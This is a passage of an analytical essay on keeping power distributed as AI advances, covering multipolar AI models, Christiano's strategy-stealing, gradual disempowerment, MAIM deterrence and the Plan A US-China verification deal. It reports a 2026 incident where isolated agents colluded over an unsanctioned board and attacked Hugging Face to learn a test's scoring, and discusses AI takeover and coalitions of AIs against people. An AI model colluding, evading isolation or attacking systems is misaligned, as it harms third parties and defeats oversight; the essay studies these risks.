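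The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a simple model of when the leader wins. It needs *A* days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival needs *D* days to prepare a defence, but starts *L* days later. The leader therefore ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The formula omits the time the AIs take to become dangerous because this delays both equally. In one example, an attack takes 100 days to prepare (*A*), a defence takes 50 (*D*) and the lag is 51 (*L*). The defence would be ready on day 101, so the attack succeeds by a day. If both AIs have fewer resources, and preparing an attack or a defence takes 50% longer, *A* rises to 150 and *D* to 75. The lag is still 51, so the defence is ready on day 126 and the attack fails. Limits on AI systems' resources could therefore help preserve a balance even if they applied to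 everybody.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer a world of many AIs, but their estimates make a single winner rather likely. They expect the lag to be long compared with the time an attack takes. They also cite research suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because the defender must find every weakness and the attacker needs only one. With enough investment, the advantage may pass to the defender. The software proofs of 2026 give reason to think that defenders now need less investment to reach that point than when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote.

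They suggest fixing weaknesses before advanced AI arrives, attaching serious consequences to failed attacks, and having more AGI projects so that the gaps between them shrink. As with the fifty firms, though, more projects would also mean more chances for disaster. Millidge notices a similar tension. If a single ruling AI would probably be bad, a developer that cannot win the race may still do good by staying close behind the winner. Buterin disagrees with this sort of reasoning. He wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, but does not think publishing the most advanced AI is enough to justify speeding up its development.

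Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their case for preferring many AIs to one on a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many share power, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and they think this gives people a better chance of survival. They accept that long wars between AIs could reverse this conclusion.

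The argument also depends on the AIs succeeding or failing independently. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. If all ten come from the same training methods and share the same flaws, the chance may be little better than 10%. And one aligned AI helps only if it can protect people from the other nine.

A balance among AIs might not last without deliberate effort. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running most of the network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin credits deliberate, coordinated action rather than the market, and worries that nobody could restore the balance once AIs were stronger than people. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that he has since proposed building products that work with a dominant company's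 service without its permission, so that customers can leave more easily. This could weaken a company whose power comes from customers who find it hard to leave, but would do less against one whose AI was much better.

### Copying a misaligned AI's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, examined whether people could keep most of their power even if some AIs were misaligned. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with about 1% of all influence, giving people about 99% in total.

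One assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equally good one. Aligned AI systems would do most of the work of gathering this influence, which people could later use for whatever they valued. If the assumption held, power could be distributed without anyone having to find and destroy every misaligned system.

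Christiano regarded the assumption as an approximation and listed many ways it could fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be hard. If people can trust only weaker systems, or have to spend heavily on supervising stronger ones, a misaligned AI with equal resources will outcompete them. Some strategies are also available only to the AI, which might threaten people with a pandemic when they could not threaten it with one in return. Persuasion may also favor the AI, since people can be talked out of their values and a machine may be much harder to persuade. And many people care more about living well now than about influence in a thousand years, so they may use up resources that an AI would save.

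The symmetry argument works best when the parties compete for shares of a fixed total. War can shrink the total, which gives a bargaining advantage to whoever minds that least. Christiano's argument also preserves people's share only from the time they have AI as good as their opponents'. If only a tenth of the AIs were aligned, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, perfect copying would leave humanity's side with about a tenth of the influence.

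### Losing influence without being conquered

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that distributed power could fail even if every AI did what its owner wanted and none attacked or outmanoeuvred people. They expect cultural institutions, as well as economic and state ones, to stop depending on people.

In the economy, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors have to follow. Wages then make up a shrinking share of income. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply companies run by AI systems. People now create most ideas and decide which to pass on, which limits the spread of ideas that harm those who hold them. If AI systems write most of what people read and act as their companions, ideas can spread because they suit the AI systems or the companies behind them. States would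 need citizens less as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government would lose less by ignoring them.

People normally use one of these institutions to correct another. For instance, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these corrections would weaken together, as rich companies could influence the government and AI-made culture could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. No one would have to plan this, because it is a multipolar trap.

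One possible reply is that people who don't work can still own AI, just as shareholders keep their dividends when a factory automates. But most people own few shares, and a state that no longer depended on its citizens might not protect shareholders' property. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, because their governments can also fund themselves without taxing many workers. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state becomes less dependent on its citizens, if those institutions exist beforehand. However, Norway still relies on its citizens to run and defend the state, which it might not do under full automation.

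In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether those who care about good things can compete over the long term with those who care only about expansion. In his extreme case, the competitors are like a swarm of locusts and want only to consume resources as fast as possible. As with Alexander's rats, anyone who spends time or resources on art has less left for growth.

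A small difference in growth can matter greatly over time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on human welfare and grows by 9%. The second group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 29% after a century, and to about 1% after five centuries. The second group loses much less ground if looking after people has a fixed cost. A cost equal to 1% of a group's wealth today would be only 0.01% of its wealth once the group was a hundred times richer. The second group could also follow Christiano and save now to spend later, provided it still had the same values by then.

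Millidge doubts that it would. AIs that learn from one another might drift from their original values even without competitive pressure, because nearly every random change would take them further from what people want. The error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe could slow this drift. But it works best for an institution that has no competitors, and in a world of many AIs, those that stopped learning might lose to those that kept learning.

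### When the strongest combine

The coalitions that are supposed to restrain a leader could also form against everyone else. Millidge points out that in most strategy games one player's gain is another's loss, while real AIs could avoid a wasteful stalemate by dividing resources among themselves in proportion to their power. People with little power would get little from such a deal. They would have real leverage only while two camps of AIs were so evenly matched that human support could decide the outcome. AIs with unrelated designs may find it harder to conspire than copies of one model, which is a reason to want varied designs as well as many AIs.

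An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes. During a security test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

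All these agents belonged to one company and faced the same test, so they had similar aims from the start. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would join forces against people. It is stronger evidence that the number of AI systems is a poor measure of how widely power is spread, since well over half of the 1,200 agents took part rather than acting as checks on the others. A plan that relies on AIs to watch one another should use systems from different developers and test whether they report each other's misconduct.

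Companies could also join forces. Under a proposal called Plan C, safety-minded laboratories would try to gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. In late 2026 Buterin argued that such a plan could make even these laboratories distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He preferred broader access to open models, wider defences, and dividing a model's weights so that no single party holds all of them. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* adds that he wanted cryptographic checks and international oversight. Forethought also proposes dividing weights, but among the governments in a joint project with a near-monopoly.

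Open models alone would not put AI beyond the control of a few suppliers. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that much seemingly decentralised technology combines "centralised production" with decentralised use. A household can run its own solar panels or AI chips, but only a large organisation can make them. If the few companies that make advanced chips sold only to one alliance, people outside it could keep running an open model on old hardware for years, but their AI would fall steadily further behind.

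## Deterrence and verified agreement between rival states

The few governments that could control the supply of advanced chips could also use that power to restrain one another without a world authority. The United States and China matter most. Each could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, or the two could agree on limits and verify each other's compliance. The most detailed proposal combines the threat of sabotage with a verified agreement.

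### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy that relies mainly on threats. They reject three other policies. If governments left developers alone, terrorists could get AI systems that are expert in hacking and virology. A voluntary halt would not stop a state from continuing in secret. A national project to build superintelligence first and monopolise it would alarm rivals so much that they might attack it.

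Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the basis of nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage is relatively easy, so a state that expects it has little to gain from the bid.

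A nuclear power can retaliate after the other side attacks. Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival's project succeeds, so it has to recognise a dangerous project in time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of a later plan that also relies on sabotage, argues that AI progress gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. American and Russian radar can detect missiles, and each government knows the other can. For AI, the evidence would be the opinion of experts who notoriously disagree.

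Suppose a rival secretly starts a dangerous project in one month out of a hundred. Intelligence officers notice 90% of these projects, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Only about 15% of their alarms would then be real. A government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would usually hit a harmless project, but waiting for certainty might take too long. If inspectors could cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 65% of alarms would be real. Deterrence works better when rivals can see into each other's data centres, which requires some kind of agreement.

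### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in July 2026, describes a verified agreement between rival states. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the government adopts one of five plans. Mowshowitz lists the five in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

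| Plan | What the American government does | Where the extra time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slower pace that both can check | Both countries hold back |
| B | Sabotages rival projects, above all China's | Rivals fall behind |
| C | Uses up its lead over China on safety work | The leader slows down until the lead is gone |
| D | Races to superintelligence | There is none |
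| S | Seeks to shut down AI development everywhere | Everyone stops |

Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D. MIRI's draft treaty would be one version of Plan S.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the four principles behind Plan A. Governments would buy time by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions. They would require "total research transparency", under which companies would publish how they design, train and align their most advanced models but keep customers' conversations private. They would spread AI widely, letting companies in many countries reach similar levels. They would keep progress reversible by destroying the data centres built after the deal if it collapsed.

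The principles depend on one another. A company that must publish its better algorithms can't keep the advantage to itself, so it has less reason to race. Companies that are behind can also catch up. Kokotajlo therefore expects AI to spread almost automatically once research is public and slower. He added reversibility because, without it, the other principles would leave the world in more danger if the deal failed.

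Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* describes how they would track the chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries strongly influenced by one of them. The two governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use whole power plants' worth of electricity. Sales records would lead investigators to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of all existing chips.

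Each side would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit, where monitoring devices would show both governments what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks engineers would need one or two years to get the devices ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

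Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies without a global regulator, and the others can see what it allows. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI, but below a ceiling on capability that their two countries raise at the same rate. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI systems can do what the best human experts do. During this pause, developers confine and monitor the systems while using them for research. AI systems take over the most dangerous powers of government only in 2040.

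The deal also covers the economy, because uneven growth could upset the balance just as a secret AI project could. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The countries in the deal, which the scenario calls the Consortium, therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit how many robots and chips each country may have. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a sympathetic review on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that the limit on robots will be the hardest part to negotiate. The United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had, and the review finds no other formula that both sides would naturally settle on.

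The scenario puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it anyway because he considers the alternatives worse. He has since changed his mind about the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

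### Why the plan does not go slower

Even if speed is the danger, Alexander argues against pausing for fifty years instead of five, mainly because agreements between rivals rarely last that long. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, 36% for twenty, and 8% for fifty.

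Hidden chips are another reason. Alexander assumes that each side cheats as much as it can, running a secret military project on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, legal compute grows a hundredfold by 2033, so the hidden chips' share of the total shrinks from 1.5% to about 0.015%, and the secret project falls far behind. But it could catch up once the legal projects pause at the level of human experts, and every further year of the pause would help it.

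Technical progress would also make the deal, like MIRI's treaty, harder to police. A model that needs a data centre the size of a city today may later need only a university's computers. Alexander accepts a few easy measures to slow this trend but fears that stopping it altogether would require authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown.

Alexander's last reason is that AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As alignment research makes AI safer, the benefit of further delay shrinks, while the risk of these other disasters keeps accumulating. Alexander thinks this argument alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries. The AI Futures Project says it would recommend a slower or faster schedule if the evidence changed.

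### The compute that the deal stores up

From about 2030, Plan A holds back new software methods while countries keep building data centres. It does this because algorithms leak easily to secret projects and can't be taken back once people know them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the new data centres to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would have far more compute to run on.

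The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length if 5% of the work cannot go faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 32 days |
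| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 19 days |

The last column illustrates a reader's objection in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more computers will not shorten the week. Even a little of this waiting would rule out an explosion that takes a day. It would not restore the original year, though, and nineteen days is still very little time for governments to react.

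Algorithms would accumulate along with compute. Companies would have to publish every new one, including those the Consortium considers too dangerous to use, so a cheater could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. As more countries and companies caught up, more of them would also be able to start an intelligence explosion. This is the problem of the fifty firms again, except that one firm could now complete one within weeks.

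How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if the risk is 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a failed Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to remove. The review on Bayesian Investor replies that safety may depend more on how much people know about alignment when an explosion begins than on how fast it is, and that the years under the deal would add to that knowledge.

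Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Mowshowitz describes as a version of MAIM. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them. In the scenario, American data centres are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada, so that a strike would kill few people and would not hit the rival's own territory. American chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States. If either country cheats, the other destroys its data centres and stops sending the messages. Kokotajlo intends this to return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

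Davidson doubts that the threat would work. The other state might need days to notice a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its models to a safe place. The threat would also be harder to carry out against a third power. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and the rest within America's, the United States could not destroy them all without China's help.

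He worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. In Plan A, the same fear could protect a cheat, since China might leave American data centres alone to save its own. China has even more reason to hold back under the scenario's figures. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost everything they had built under the deal, they would be left with reserves in the old proportions, 80% and 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would also have to destroy America's robots and chip factories to stop a quick recovery, and would lose its own in return, so most of the physical economy in both countries would be destroyed too.

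*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that someone would carry out the threat for a reason unrelated to superintelligence. A country that depended less on AI might cripple both economies to come out ahead, or an unstable president might give the order. Both worries could be justified, since a government might hesitate when the evidence of cheating was ambiguous but still be tempted to carry out the threat during a war over something else.

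Davidson suggests that, as the stored compute grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI systems a power over war and peace that they would not otherwise have under Plan A until 2040. He also suggests reversing the order by first stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. Governments could still build more hardware later, but they would find it very hard to destroy hardware they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that models improved this way may be harder to understand. Davidson leans only slightly towards this order, and thinks the AI Futures Project is unsure too.

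Davidson also fears that the deal would help China too much by giving it nearly as much compute as the United States and access to every American algorithm. If the deal failed and nobody carried out the threat, China could win the race, which he thinks would probably produce a single global dictator. He still believes Plan A would lower the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of this outcome.

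### Who would settle a dispute

Inspectors can find out whether a company is using a new training method, but they can't settle whether the method should be legal. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators are frightened because they can no longer test before release everything a model will be able to do. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, the Consortium bans what most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

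*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is what rivals do without an agreement. Treaties usually narrow what there is to bargain about, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is meant to do. Plan A explains in detail how each country could ruin the other but offers no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, and a government would want to see one before it gave a rival the power to ruin its economy. Such a procedure may also be hard to create, because two members that disagree have no majority and neither is likely to let other countries break the tie.

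Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and he would gladly accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. He also argued that transparency and mutual threats would improve on the present situation even if governments muddled through everything else. That is a good defence of the deal once it exists, but it is less help in getting governments to sign, which was the critic's main concern.

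According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says a deal between the United States and China would look less like a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out separately than like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials in both governments would be in constant contact. The Americans and Soviets managed this even though they had been close to enemies shortly before and the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. But they agreed on whom they were fighting, and their cooperation ended soon after the enemy surrendered. Chinese and American officials might not agree that superintelligence was the enemy, particularly if one side thought it was about to win the race to build it.

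Whether China would want the deal depends on what it expects without one. The scenario assumes that China is behind, knows it, and would welcome a tie. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, is unsure whether it will grow, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it did not realise how much a few months could matter. The United States would then have more reason to sign, since the country that is falling behind generally gains most from a deal. Some critics whom Mowshowitz quotes expect China to insist on equality and the United States to insist on staying ahead. No terms would then satisfy both, unless each feared superintelligence more than it feared the other.

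### Who could read what people ask AI

Plan A lets inspectors connect to the cables in data centres to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. The same connections could let a government read what people type into AI systems. By 2040, what they type might include most business plans, political strategies and private worries.

The plan reserves some compute for services that keep no record of their users' conversations, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this protection is weak. Fully private services could use at most the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Services that are private only some of the time could use another 100 million, and services with no such protection could use 100 billion. If the world reached all three limits, about one-millionth of the total would be fully private. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid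 the monitored data centres by running a good model at home. The plan relies on elaborate threats to keep each country from cheating the other, but it has nothing comparable to keep a government from spying on its own citizens.

Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private compute and without the ban on open models. This large concession suggests that Plan A could avoid much of the loss of privacy. But according to a reply from the scenario's side in the same discussion, open models would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually. The hope is that defences of the kind Buterin favours would prevent the worst.

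Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly objects that the inspections can detect a country that breaks the deal but not a government that abuses it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the scenario's writers, replies that the American government can already look inside data centres when it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see what it sees. They would see research, which the plan would make public, but not private conversations, which nobody proposes to publish. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the government must now give a company a reason before it can demand records. It would not need to give one if it had direct access to the hardware.

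Other critics reject the whole approach. The writer Ramez Naam grants that the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian but thinks its methods violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Alexander wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in response to people who called the plan a "global panopticon". His case is strong for chip tracking, since a register of advanced chips would reveal little about ordinary people, but weaker for the taps. The plan would be much easier to defend if it counted chips and watched only for large training runs than if it gave officials access to everyone's questions.

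### Forecasts, hopes and fixed plans

Richard Ngo criticised the plan in the essay *Selective Optimism*. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo complains that readers cannot tell which events in the story are goals and which are included for realism. The writers reply that they published a supplement to separate the two, though they wish they had done this better. They also say the problem is inherent in telling a story. Alexander says the basic rule is that America makes wise choices because the writers say so, while other countries behave as they plausibly would.

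The plan assumes that the Consortium's members will ban the right research, pause at the right time and keep their nerve for a decade. No American president could guarantee any of that, so it is harder to justify than assuming that whoever adopts a recommendation will act as wisely as it advises. If governments bargain as badly as the players of Intelligence Rising did, they could set up the plan's inspections and threats but fail to make the good decisions it depends on.

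Ngo also expects AI to change the economy more slowly than it does in the scenario. Mowshowitz agrees that the growth figures are optimistic but thinks slower growth would hardly affect the recommendations. It could, however, make the plan less popular. Governments in the scenario share the new wealth through a "citizens' dividend", which is partly why the writers expect the public to tolerate a long slowdown. With ordinary growth, people would still face the restrictions but see fewer of the benefits.

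Krier also objects more broadly that the plan settles too much in advance. Societies normally learn by trial and error, and he would keep it that way except for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He rejects the claim that limiting capability would help AI spread, comparing it to calling rent control a policy for building houses. He also expects companies that must publish their discoveries to make fewer of them. Plan A's proponents welcome that effect, since they want fewer new algorithms anyway. They say the plan allows more trial and error than a race would, because it gives everyone ten extra years to test methods and change the rules, with the evidence public.

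Both sides have a point, because some parts of the plan are easier to change than others. Governments could adjust the capability ceiling every year, but they could not make published research secret again, and bringing data centres home from Mongolia would be expensive. A commenter on the writers' response observes that compulsory transparency is itself a very large change to start with. The writers say the plan could also work with weaker disclosure rules, which would be a more cautious way to begin.

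Krier also asks what would happen to Taiwan. The response to him explains why China might want a deal but does not discuss Taiwan, even though Taiwanese factories make most of the chips that the two governments would have to control jointly.

Many of these arguments depend on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is unsure. He would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinary pandemic, and on being much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have often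 ignored what they once called red lines. The signs might also appear too late, because an AI system that automates research inside a laboratory could start an intelligence explosion before many people had lost their jobs.

### The case for a full halt

Nate Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects AI-assisted alignment research to go wrong, so he would prefer Plan S. He does not think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that frightens leaders into a full halt if humanity were unusually competent and lucky.

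The scenario is sympathetic to Plan S but argues that few governments would agree to it and that it would not last. A halt has no natural end, and it offers voters none of the wealth that Plan A promises. *Plan A, by AI-2040* adds that a secret project would be more dangerous during a halt, because everyone else would have stopped, and that some of the most promising safety research would slow down. The review also questions the scenario's claim that AI research could become as taboo as human cloning. The line between legal and illegal work would be much less clear than in biology, so enforcement would probably require intrusive surveillance by AI.

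These objections show that a halt would be difficult, but most of them also apply to Plan A, which pauses at a level that a secret project could overtake and depends on governments keeping their promises for years. The two differ mainly in what the world would have if the agreement failed. After ten years of Plan A, people would know more about alignment and own up to ten thousand times as much compute, whereas a halt of the same length that also covered chip factories would leave them with less of both. People should prefer Plan A if they expect alignment research to succeed within a decade, and the halt if they expect it to fail.

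The two camps could still work together for some time. Both need inspectors, monitoring devices and a register of chips before they can do anything else, and either arrangement could change into the other once these were in place. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

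The United States and China began discussing some of these ideas within months of the scenario's publication. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel would be useful under MAIM or Plan A because a government could use it to explain an accident quickly, which might prevent an attack by a rival that had mistaken the accident for something worse.

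Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

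A promise about military decisions would be hard to check, even if it were in writing. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or simply approved it. The promise would also leave both countries free to train any AI system they liked. Neither government has announced limits on training, a shared list of chips or visits by the other's inspectors, so the talks have not yet reached the first step of Plan A. The talks show that the two governments can discuss the subject while competing over it, but some of Plan A's critics doubt that either would accept such a deal, and the talks have not shown otherwise.

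Efforts to include more parties have produced weaker commitments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories could therefore learn from one another's accidents, but they could not restrain the American and Chinese governments, whose rivalry worries Hendrycks and Kokotajlo most.

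Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about thirteen months after that deadline. If governments began work on monitoring devices only after the framework was finished, and the devices took the one or two years Alexander expects, inspectors would get them between late 2028 and late 2029.

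## The claim that the choice is world government or ruin

Agreements between rivals take years to negotiate and are easy to break. Some people who expect them to fail conclude that only two outcomes are possible in the long run, world government or catastrophe. In the 1940s, atomic scientists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell used this claim about nuclear weapons to argue for world government. The investor Peter Thiel now warns that fear of AI and other dangers will lead people to accept the same argument, and he considers world government a catastrophe too.

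### One world or none

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of American scientists published *One World or None*, a book of short essays for the public. The contributors included Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to New York. The book sold more than 100,000 copies, and a short film with the same title came out that year.

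The title offers two options, but the people who used it wanted several different things. Einstein wanted nations to hand their military power to a body above them, while Szilard asked whether inspections could prevent an arms race. The film's narrator demands that the United Nations establish "a worldwide control of atomic energy". Thiel and Sam Wolfe quote this line in First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) and call the film propaganda for world government, but the narrator is demanding control of only one technology. They also quote Oppenheimer agreeing that atomic war would come without world government. Yet the official plan he helped write in 1946 was narrower. An international agency would have owned the uranium mines and run the dangerous factories, and countries would have kept their own governments and ordinary armies.

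Russell argued that only a world government that held all the major weapons could prevent an atomic war. He reasoned that states with no authority above them would sooner or later go to war, and that a treaty banning atomic bombs would not help because each side would start making them again once the war began. He accepted that a world government might have to begin with force and hoped it would become milder later. Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, he wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war.

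In *The Future of Man*, a 1951 article for The Atlantic, Russell expected one of three outcomes before the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single world government.

### What happened instead

None of the three had happened by the end of 2000. The United States had proposed a version of Oppenheimer's plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the new system was working. It tested its own bomb in 1949. After that, the superpowers relied on deterrence and added agreements one at a time.

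Thiel and Wolfe say John F. Kennedy revived the "one world" project in a 1963 speech about lasting peace. But Kennedy also used that speech to announce talks on banning nuclear tests, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty against testing in the air, in space and under water. The treaty created no world body, and each government monitored the others with its own instruments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later, and under it most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

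This history shows that the world could go decades without either a world government or a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year since the Soviet test, the world would have had only about a 2% chance of getting through the next 77 years, so the true risk was probably lower. But at 1% a year the chance would have been 46%, so the world may simply have been lucky. Russell's deadline was wrong, but defenders of the slogan can still say that ruin will come later, because the slogan sets no date.

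### Thiel's version

Thiel describes the choice in religious terms, as one between the Antichrist and Armageddon. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a final tyrant who imitates Christ and deceives the world. Thiel also uses the word for a type of ruler or political system that aims to create a single world state. He uses "Armageddon", the last battle in the Book of Revelation, to mean destruction by nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI.

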